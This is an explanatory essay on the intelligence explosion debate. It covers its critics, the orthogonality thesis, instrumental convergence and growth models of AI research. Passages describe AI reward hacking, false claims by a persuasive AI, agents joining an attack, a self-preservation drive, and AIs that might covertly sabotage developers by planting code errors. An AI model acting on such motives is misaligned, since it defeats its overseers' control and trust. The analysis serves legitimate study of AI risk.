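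In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky says that what matters is how many kinds of surroundings a mind can cope with, and that no major writer on the subject thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its surroundings. People can work on the Moon, drive cars and fly aircraft, none of which evolution prepared them for, and he expects they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control desk. He also argues that evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop without other people, because nearly all human infants have grown up among them, but that it doesn't follow that nobody could build such a mind.

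Yudkowsky also uses the board game Go to answer the point about culture. Human players rely on centuries of recorded games and on strong teachers. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned partly from those records. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days. But Go, like chess, suits AI unusually well, and most of human culture is not like a board game.

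Language models are a better reply to Chollet than Go is, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written and so begin with much of the culture that a child has to absorb. But the same fact suggests a limit. Bostrom suggests that an AI might leap ahead by absorbing the Library of Congress, and Thorstad replies that humanity already has the library and it has taken us only so far.

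The claim that the environment is the bottleneck is harder to dismiss. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds a simple model of it. A researcher has a pool of ideas to test, and a fraction *r* of them would work. With probability *β* the researcher picks the best idea, and otherwise picks at random. A more intelligent researcher has a higher *β*, but each test takes just as long. The chance of picking a useful idea is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*, so the cleverer researcher is faster by a factor of

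(*β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*r*) / (*β*₂ + (1 − *β*₂)*r*).

Suppose *β* is 0.9 for the cleverer researcher and 0.1 for the other. If half of the ideas work, the cleverer one is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred works, the cleverer one is 8.3 times as fast, and the advantage can never exceed 9 times, however few ideas work. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser took nearly 100 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

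Luuk's limit, however, depends on the assumption that both researchers have the same ideas and run the same tests. A better mind might think of ideas that the other would never have, or find a test that takes a day instead of a year. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, where tests can be very fast. Much AI research is purely digital, so the limit is a stronger objection to rapid progress in medicine than to a software explosion.

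In his last argument, Chollet sees science as the closest thing we have to a self-improving system. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries, and research effort has grown enormously. Yet he thinks science advances at a roughly linear pace, and according to Mind Matters (2018) he expects intelligence to do the same as AI and civilisation develop.

"Linear" is hard to interpret here, because scientific progress has no natural unit. Science also differs importantly from the proposed AI loop, in which the researchers themselves would get better. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence, which has not changed much, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. Science has gained better tools and many more scientists, but the scientists' brains have stayed about the same.

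The objection is still partly right. If steady progress has required ever more scientists, an AI loop would have to increase its research ability very quickly just to keep progress steady, and even faster to produce an explosion.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI could come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim, one that starts out very improbable and so needs very strong evidence.

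Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So even if AI's improvement is speeding up, defenders of the argument still have to explain why this would continue through many rounds of improvement.

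Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the opposite. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He thinks problems would get harder for machines too, though machines might be better at remembering what earlier researchers found. A single bottleneck could also slow the whole process, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear gains in performance.

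The last point depends on the units used to measure performance. As Ord showed in discussing Elo ratings, a linear gain in chess rating is also an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders to propose a measure on which performance grows exponentially. Those odds would qualify, though it is not obvious that they measure intelligence.

Thorstad's strongest evidence, that discoveries are getting harder to make, concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, as he acknowledges. In the proposed loop, the amount of research would grow, because each improvement would provide more or better researchers. If discoveries became twice as hard to make while research capacity tripled, progress would still speed up.

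Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than some defenders need. Chalmers requires only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI+. If that meant a hundredfold increase in intelligence over 30 years, steady growth of about 17% a year would be enough. That would still be remarkable, but chips improved faster for half a century, with a large increase in effort. Three years of progress in one year would also not be a singularity in Thorstad's sense.

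Thorstad makes a good case that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish sustained acceleration. His conclusion that such acceleration is improbable is less convincing, because weak arguments for a claim are not evidence against it. How low the starting probability should be is also a matter of judgement, since nobody has yet seen what happens when AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

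### Hutter's view from inside and outside

Marcus Hutter, who helped invent the universal intelligence measure, asked what people would observe during an intelligence explosion. His paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) responds to Chalmers and distinguishes growth in speed from growth in intelligence.

In 1996, Yudkowsky calculated how quickly computing speed could grow once AI takes over the design work. He assumed that speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. The first doubling therefore takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but physical limits would stop the process well short of that.

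Hutter points out that an intelligence explosion might not be clearly visible from either inside or outside. If a simulated society and its surroundings speed up together, each doubling still seems to its members to take two years, and only the outside world appears to slow down. People outside would know that a great deal was happening but might be unable to follow it, because, for example, perfectly compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who can't decode them.

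Outsiders, however, could measure progress without following the thinking, by counting the working chips, proofs and medicines that came out. These would arrive faster and faster by the outsiders' calendar. The definition of an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months also uses that calendar, so a process that felt steady from inside could still meet it. Comparing calendar time with the AIs' own time also suggests a way to tell whether a society of AIs has become more intelligent or only faster. It has gained only speed if it solves more problems per calendar year but no more per year of its own time, and it has become more intelligent if it solves harder problems in the same amount of its own time.

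### Sixty years without an explosion

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky made his calculation predicted a singularity by 2021. Both dates have passed. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years without a single example of sustained self-improvement should make people more sceptical. He says that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025, and that experiments in self-improvement made modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off.

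The failed dates are a good reason to distrust forecasts, including confident new ones. They are weak evidence against Good's argument, which is about what would happen if a machine surpassed people at designing machines. For nearly all of those sixty years no machine came close, so the argument went largely untested.

The experiments in which gains levelled off are more relevant. They show that a self-improvement loop can run and still produce shrinking gains, as Chalmers's critics predict. But they involved systems much weaker than a human researcher, inside frameworks that people had designed, so they don't show what more capable systems would do.

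El Louadi also compares the rise in annual research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with smaller annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Part of that decline was inevitable, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the best models were already getting most questions right. The rise in spending is better evidence of diminishing returns, although it covers a period in which people still did most of the work. For AI to drive a self-sustaining loop, each improvement would have to add enough research ability to produce the next.

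### Which grows faster

The disagreement is therefore about how quickly discoveries get harder to make compared with how quickly researchers get better or more numerous. In the software loop, the returns to research measure this balance. They are the number of times AI efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and a company has a fixed number of chips. If its models become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many automated researchers. Each doubling of the total research done so far requires twice as much work as the last, so how long it takes depends on how much the workforce has grown.

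| Returns to research | Growth in the workforce when total research doubles | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 2 | 4 times | Half as long |

If the figure is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though AI keeps improving, whereas above 1 each takes less time. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research on algorithms allow for either, with a good chance that the figure is above 1. Those estimates come from years in which people made the discoveries. They may also be too high for a company with a fixed number of chips, because automated researchers would have to share those chips with their own experiments.

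A single measurement wouldn't settle the matter either, because returns above 1 would start the acceleration but could fall below 1 as the easier discoveries ran out. That might happen after efficiency had improved tenfold or a billionfold, and only the billionfold improvement would look much like the explosion Good had in mind.

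## The orthogonality thesis and the motives of a superintelligence

Chalmers noted that a machine able to build a better successor might have no interest in doing so. What such a machine would want depends partly on whether high intelligence brings particular goals with it. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

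The orthogonality thesis matters to the argument for an intelligence explosion because of a second claim, instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals. If greater intelligence is one of those things, nearly any capable AI would have a reason to improve itself. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that anyone will build a superintelligence, or when.

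### Bostrom's thesis and its limits

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures the thesis as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. The axes are at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), and almost every point stands for a possible agent. Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The last, the paperclip maximiser, has become the standard example.

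Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Neither this skill nor having a goal requires feelings. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals.

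Both philosophers allow exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time.

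People use the orthogonality thesis to make claims of different strengths. The weak version is that a superintelligence with almost any goal is possible. The strong version is that arbitrary goals are likely in practice, or that all goals are equally easy to build in. The weak version provides little support for the strong one, just as Georges Perec's novel without the letter e shows that such novels are possible but not that they are common.

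Bostrom defends only the weak version. He says it might be hard to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing, and he thinks a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. Armstrong also argues for a claim of intermediate strength, that if people can build superintelligent AI at all, they could build it with an extremely wide range of goals. But he adds that developers will aim at a small part of that range, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

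### Arguments that such minds are possible

One argument for the orthogonality thesis relies on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. The belief that a bridge is about to collapse keeps people off it only if they want to stay alive. If Hume was right, greater intelligence could give a machine more accurate beliefs, including beliefs about right and wrong, without giving it any new desires.

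Many philosophers reject Hume's view, and Bostrom tries not to depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also have nothing much like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

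Armstrong argues from possible designs rather than from a theory of motivation. He begins with AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, which works with any reward signal and pursues it about as well as any agent could. No computer can run AIXI, but suppose that it existed and had to design a machine for our world that would pursue the same goal. If it succeeded, such a machine is possible, even though AIXI itself isn't. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some goals even AIXI would fail to design such a machine, and so would a human society with huge resources and a million years to try. The argument makes such failure hard to explain, though it doesn't prove that AIXI would succeed.

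Armstrong's argument about AI of roughly human ability starts from the variety of human goals. People have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and a digital copy of a brain would presumably share the original's goals. He then suggests combining two programs. The first measures progress towards some goal and threatens to erase the second if there is none. The second could be any human-level AI that wants to survive, and it would pursue that goal much as a person obeys someone holding a gun. Together, the two programs would amount to a single intelligent system with that goal.

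Armstrong's argument about superhuman AI relies on an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level paperclip maximiser could ask it which action would lead to the most paperclips and then take that action. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and Armstrong finds it implausible that this skill would be available only for certain goals. This answers the possible objection that a truly superintelligent oracle would refuse to help. He also points out that designers who expected their machine's goals to drift towards morality could try to prevent it, and all of them would have to fail for the orthogonality thesis to be false.

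Armstrong accepts that this doesn't prove the thesis for machines that people could build. It makes the weak version very plausible, but doesn't show how often real training methods would produce a machine with strange or harmful goals.

### Evidence from trained systems

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) sees further support for the orthogonality thesis in the way developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward for certain results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the program may become extremely good at getting it. Some game-playing programs learned to move in circles endlessly because that earned more points than playing as the designers intended.

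Dung's view that the reward determines such a system's final goal may be too simple. Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let the program open more chests. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the program still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys, although nobody had rewarded it for collecting them. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

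Much more capable systems have also behaved badly. The AI that out-persuaded elite debaters made some false claims, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These cases show that great skill doesn't guarantee honesty or restraint. They support only the weak version, because a few cases don't show how often training produces bad goals, and none of these systems was a superintelligence. It also isn't clear that the systems had bad final goals, since false claims and break-ins can be ways of completing a task that people have set.

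### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

If a superintelligence reasons better than people about everything else, it should reason better about ethics too. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Armstrong's examples point the other way and include the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis. These cases are weak evidence about machines, because all these people had human brains and upbringings.

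The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more detailed version of this objection. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as part of his evidence. If so, a system with high general intelligence might be moral by default, and removing its morality might damage its other abilities.

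Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral knowledge. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser might write the best ethics papers and still have no interest in following their advice. This defends the weak version of the thesis well, but Railton doesn't dispute that version. The reply is less effective against his claim about what usually happens. It explains why a machine that already cares only about paperclips would keep doing so, whereas Railton's claim is about which goals a machine would acquire as it learned.

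Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, can try to show that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Dung takes the following argument from Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

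The third premise is a strong form of moral internalism. None of the premises is eccentric. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

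Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. But Dung thinks the argument fails even if moral judgements must motivate anyone who makes them. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They deny only that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgements. In the same way, strong internalism would allow for a machine that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. It would imply only that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

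A realist could answer that a mind incapable of genuine moral judgement lacks an important kind of understanding and so isn't fully superintelligent, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for such gaps. He also says that the orthogonality thesis would survive even if some moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an excellent planner might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. Moral realism may therefore be true and still offer little protection. The better hope for a moral superintelligence is that something like Railton's link exists in machines, or that developers manage to train good goals into them.

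### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom develops the same idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns as a means to other things they want, without feeling any drive to do so. He lists five aims that would be useful for a wide range of final goals:

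- **Self-preservation.** A paperclip maximiser that someone has switched off makes no more paperclips.
- **Keeping its final goals.** If it stopped caring about paperclips, it would probably make fewer of them.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** A more intelligent machine would find better ways of making paperclips.
- **Better technology.** More efficient factories would get more paperclips out of the same steel.
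- **Resources.** More steel, energy and computing power would allow more production.

The goal of cognitive enhancement supplies the motive for an intelligence explosion. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence. If so, nobody needs to give an AI the goal of becoming superintelligent. Under the orthogonality thesis, its final goal could be almost anything, and instrumental convergence predicts that it will seek more intelligence anyway.

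Bostrom is more cautious than many who summarize his view about whether an agent would seek more intelligence. An agent that can consult reliable experts may have little use for becoming more intelligent itself, and doing so takes time and resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The incentive to become more intelligent is greatest for an agent that has a fairly unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it might then gain control of the entire future.

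A limited goal would not always limit the resources an AI tries to acquire. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as this used up nothing it valued. Even a slight preference for saving effort would stop it, so the example is better evidence of how careful a designer would have to be than of what most machines would do.

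Philosophers still disagree about how much instrumental convergence predicts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite it as one reason to doubt that people will succeed in giving very powerful AI human values, a position they defend in a reply to several critics. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, questions whether developers need to build AI with goals that make the problem so severe. It accepts that alien motives would be dangerous in a system that chose its actions for their long-term results and pursued those results extremely hard. An AI that mostly did what people asked, within rules it wouldn't break, would have much less reason to accumulate power or rebuild itself. The motive premise therefore requires an intelligent system with a goal that extends far enough into the future, and matters enough to the system, to make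 self-improvement worthwhile.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this requires general intelligence, a greater version of what people have. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. They are addressing the argument that AI threatens human survival, but the motive premise for an intelligence explosion has the same structure, because it combines a mind able to redesign itself with a goal it never revises.

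The paperclip maximiser illustrates the dilemma. Suppose first that its intelligence is purely instrumental and confined to the factory. It chooses the wire, bending speed and delivery schedule, and nobody can do this better. But its model of the world contains only wire and machines, so it can't consider that someone might switch it off, or that a better AI would make more paperclips. It is about as dangerous as a chess engine, and it will never start an intelligence explosion.

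Now suppose the paperclip machine can think about anything relevant, not just its factory. It realises that it can't make paperclips if someone unplugs it, that more computing power would help and that people might get in its way. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop there. A mind that can work this out should also be able to think that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than paperclips. Human beings can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. If the machine can do the same, its intelligence can affect its goal. If it can't, it seems to lack the general intelligence that was supposed to make it dangerous.

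Dung answers that the machine could think all these thoughts and still have no reason to change. It would judge a change of goal, like any other action, by how many paperclips were likely to result, and caring about people would probably lead to fewer. This also answers the charge that the line between the two groups of thoughts is arbitrary. The thought "I can't make paperclips if I am switched off" affects what the machine does because it is a fact about how to get paperclips. "Paperclips aren't worth much" may be true, and the machine may even agree, but it has no bearing on how to make more of them.

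Müller and Cannon's own contrast between a foot soldier and a general fits this answer. The soldier carries out orders, while the general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general considers far more than the soldier does and changes her immediate aims as the situation changes, but always in order to win. A mind can have very broad understanding and still use it for a single purpose.

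People do change their deepest goals, however, so Dung needs to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. He suggests that people's true final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. That is unconvincing, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His better suggestion is that training may fix an AI's goals by a process that has little to do with its reasoning, and that the same may not be true of people.

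The dilemma therefore fails against the weak version, but it exposes an assumption in the example. The paperclip maximiser has one goal, stated exactly and kept separate from everything else it knows. A real AI might have many vague and conflicting goals, as people do, and would have to reflect on them to decide what to do. Its goals might then change as it became more intelligent. They would not necessarily move towards human morality, but we could be less confident that such a system would single-mindedly protect its goals and increase its power.

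### Would an AI want a better successor?

Two of the aims on Bostrom's list, becoming more intelligent and preserving one's goals, can conflict. Becoming more intelligent helps an agent achieve its goals but might also change them. Salib, a law professor, uses this conflict to object to the motive premise. People have reason to fear AI more capable than themselves because nobody knows how to ensure that it has the goals its makers want, which is called alignment. Salib argues that an AI considering whether to create a more capable successor would face the same problem.

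If a paperclip maximiser builds a more powerful machine to collect steel, the new machine might dismantle its creator for the metal. The maximiser could instead copy its own goal into the successor, but if that goal is "maximise the paperclips that I make", the successor would be a superior competitor. Even training both machines on the same reward might not help, because of goal misgeneralisation. The first machine may have learned to value bending metal into paperclips, while the second discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The first machine would then consider the successor a failure, even though it makes more paperclips.

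According to Salib, whether AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and solving alignment. If it recognises the risk first, it pauses until it has solved alignment, but if it can solve alignment by then, it never has a reason to stop. Salib expects recognising the risk to be the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

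The same argument appears elsewhere, including in the forum posts *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* and *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* ("foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion). The second post raises the possible answer that alignment may be hard for people because AI is so different from a human brain, in which case an AI might find it easier to align a slightly altered version of itself.

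Small steps might also reduce the risk. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems of roughly human ability could begin by building a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust. The proposal is about AI that already works for people, but an AI with other goals could try the same approach. In a shorter version of his paper, Salib considers an AI that improves gradually and watches for changes in its goals. He points out that once its goals had changed, it would want to keep the new ones. It would therefore have to detect the change just before it happened, which he doubts it could do without understanding its own workings in detail.

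Some improvements hardly affect an AI's goals, such as running the same program on faster chips or replacing a slow calculation with a quicker one that gives identical results. Salib replies that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities, and that building chips would take long enough for people to notice. The first reply seems weak for modest increases in speed. Faster chips and quicker calculations could bring an AI much closer to speed superintelligence, though perhaps not to better thinking.

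An AI might also accept the risk. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a billion paperclips by itself. A successor would make a trillion if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor would produce more paperclips on average if the chance of it sharing the goal were above one in a thousand. Waiting could be better still. If ten years of research raised that chance from 50% to 99%, the expected number of paperclips would nearly double. So an AI with an unlimited goal has a reason to delay, as Salib says, but not to hold back for ever. An AI that only had to fill one order, and was almost certain to succeed, would have almost nothing to gain from building a successor.

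The length of the delay depends on what would happen to the AI in the meantime. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within a year would lose little by risking building its own successor. Competition also shortens the delay, because if 99 AIs wait and one doesn't, that one still builds a successor. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, since they could show one another their code and, at first, there might be very few of them. But working out another AI's plans from its code could require much the same understanding of how AI works as alignment does.

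The objection shows that having a goal doesn't automatically lead an AI to improve itself. It applies less to an intelligence explosion that people start deliberately. Companies already use their current models to help develop the next ones, and a model can do the research it is asked to do without wanting a better successor. Salib accepts that people could push AI beyond human ability in this way. He suggests that AIs might resist by corrupting data or planting errors in code, but they would need long-term goals and would have to hide this from their developers.

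## The mathematics of self-improvement

Companies can keep using AI to build better AI regardless of the AI's goals. How fast that loop would run is partly a mathematical question. Equations show which numbers determine whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but they can't settle the question because nobody knows those numbers well.

### The growth equation

Let *A* be the ability of the best AI at AI research. The simplest equation for a self-improvement loop is

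dA/dt = kA^p.

The left-hand side is the rate at which *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent *p* sets how much the pace depends on the ability already reached. If *p* is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and *A* rises by the same amount every year. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If *p* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples the rate.

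Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year. The table shows *A* for three values of *p*.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The three curves are hard to tell apart after a year. In the last column, the first doubling takes about 1.17 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Mathematicians call the point where the value becomes infinite a singularity, a narrower meaning than the word has in most writing about the future.

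In this equation, any *p* above 1 leads to a singularity, but it may be a long way off. With the same starting values, it arrives after 1/(0.5 × (*p* − 1)) years, which is 20 years if *p* is 1.1 and 200 years if *p* is 1.01.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI ability to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation might describe part of the process well but fail before the singularity. The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad cites is an example of the equation with *p* = 2. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model was fitted to two thousand years of data and predicted a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

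### Replacing researchers with AI

The growth equation doesn't explain where *p* comes from. Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research by people:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two symbols stand for two obstacles:

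- **Duplicated effort (λ).** Researchers who work at the same time repeat some of one another's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.68 times as fast.
- **Ideas getting harder to find (β).** If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves each time technology doubles.

In Jones's model, growth slows down if the number of researchers is fixed. Steady growth requires that number to keep rising, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With those values, a 4% annual rise in research effort produces technological growth of 1.25% a year.

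Now suppose AI does all the research. If *C* is the amount of computing power and *A* measures how efficiently AI uses it, the research workforce is *C* × *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, so this is the growth equation again with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if *p* is above 1, so λ must exceed β. Equivalently, the returns to research, λ/β, must be above 1. Each doubling of *A* doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining problems harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

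*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) works through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of uncertain estimates from three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and *A* reaches infinity in the equation about two months later. Chan and colleagues take the infinity as a sign that the model has broken down, since people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

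Their value of λ is surprisingly high, because duplicated effort keeps λ at 1 or below in Jones's model. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would not accelerate. But lowering λ means lowering β too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the level of AI technology has no natural unit, so ratios such as λ/β can be estimated more directly from past data than λ and β separately. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays at 1.39, β falls to 0.72. Growth still accelerates, because that depends on the ratio, but the singularity comes after about 26 months instead of 19, because the sharpness of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which is now smaller.

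Papers use the letter *r* for different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent *p*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses *r* for the ratio and γ for the exponent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes φ for the power of *A* in Jones's equation, which is 1 − β. It is easy to confuse the ratio with the exponent without noticing, because the threshold is 1 for both, and in Chan and colleagues' example both happen to be about 1.39. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, the ratio would be 2 but the exponent would be only 1.3.

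The equation also helps compare ways to slow the loop. If a company always gave half its automated researchers other work, *k* would fall but *p* would stay the same. With Chan and colleagues' values, the singularity would take 2.6 times as long to arrive. To lower *p*, the company would have to divert a growing share of its researchers. Li and colleagues calculate that diverting 47% of the workforce once AI was ten times as capable as today, rising to 85% once it was a thousand times as capable, would turn the acceleration into steady exponential growth.

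### More researchers or better ones

In the derivation above, AI becomes cheaper to run, which lets a company run more copies, but it does not become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it something like a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues consider a version in which better training methods lead to more capable systems instead of more copies. This version gives the same equation if research labour rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

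Tadepalli objects to treating numbers and ability as interchangeable. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Growth keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

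- **Efficiency:** λη > β, where η is the percentage rise in efficiency when *A* rises by 1%. If η is 1, this is the threshold from Jones's equation.
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β, where μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do when *A* rises by 1%. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

Neither condition can make up for the other. If AI can do 90% of the tasks at almost no cost, people still have to do the remaining 10%. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, total research output can't exceed ten times what the people would achieve alone, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's calculations use a σ of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370 times. If AI instead learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work,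 and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

This model describes more realistically what better AI contributes, but it covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers and leaves out the chips they need for experiments or training. In simulations based on recent trends, both conditions hold about half the time.

### Accelerating without reaching infinity

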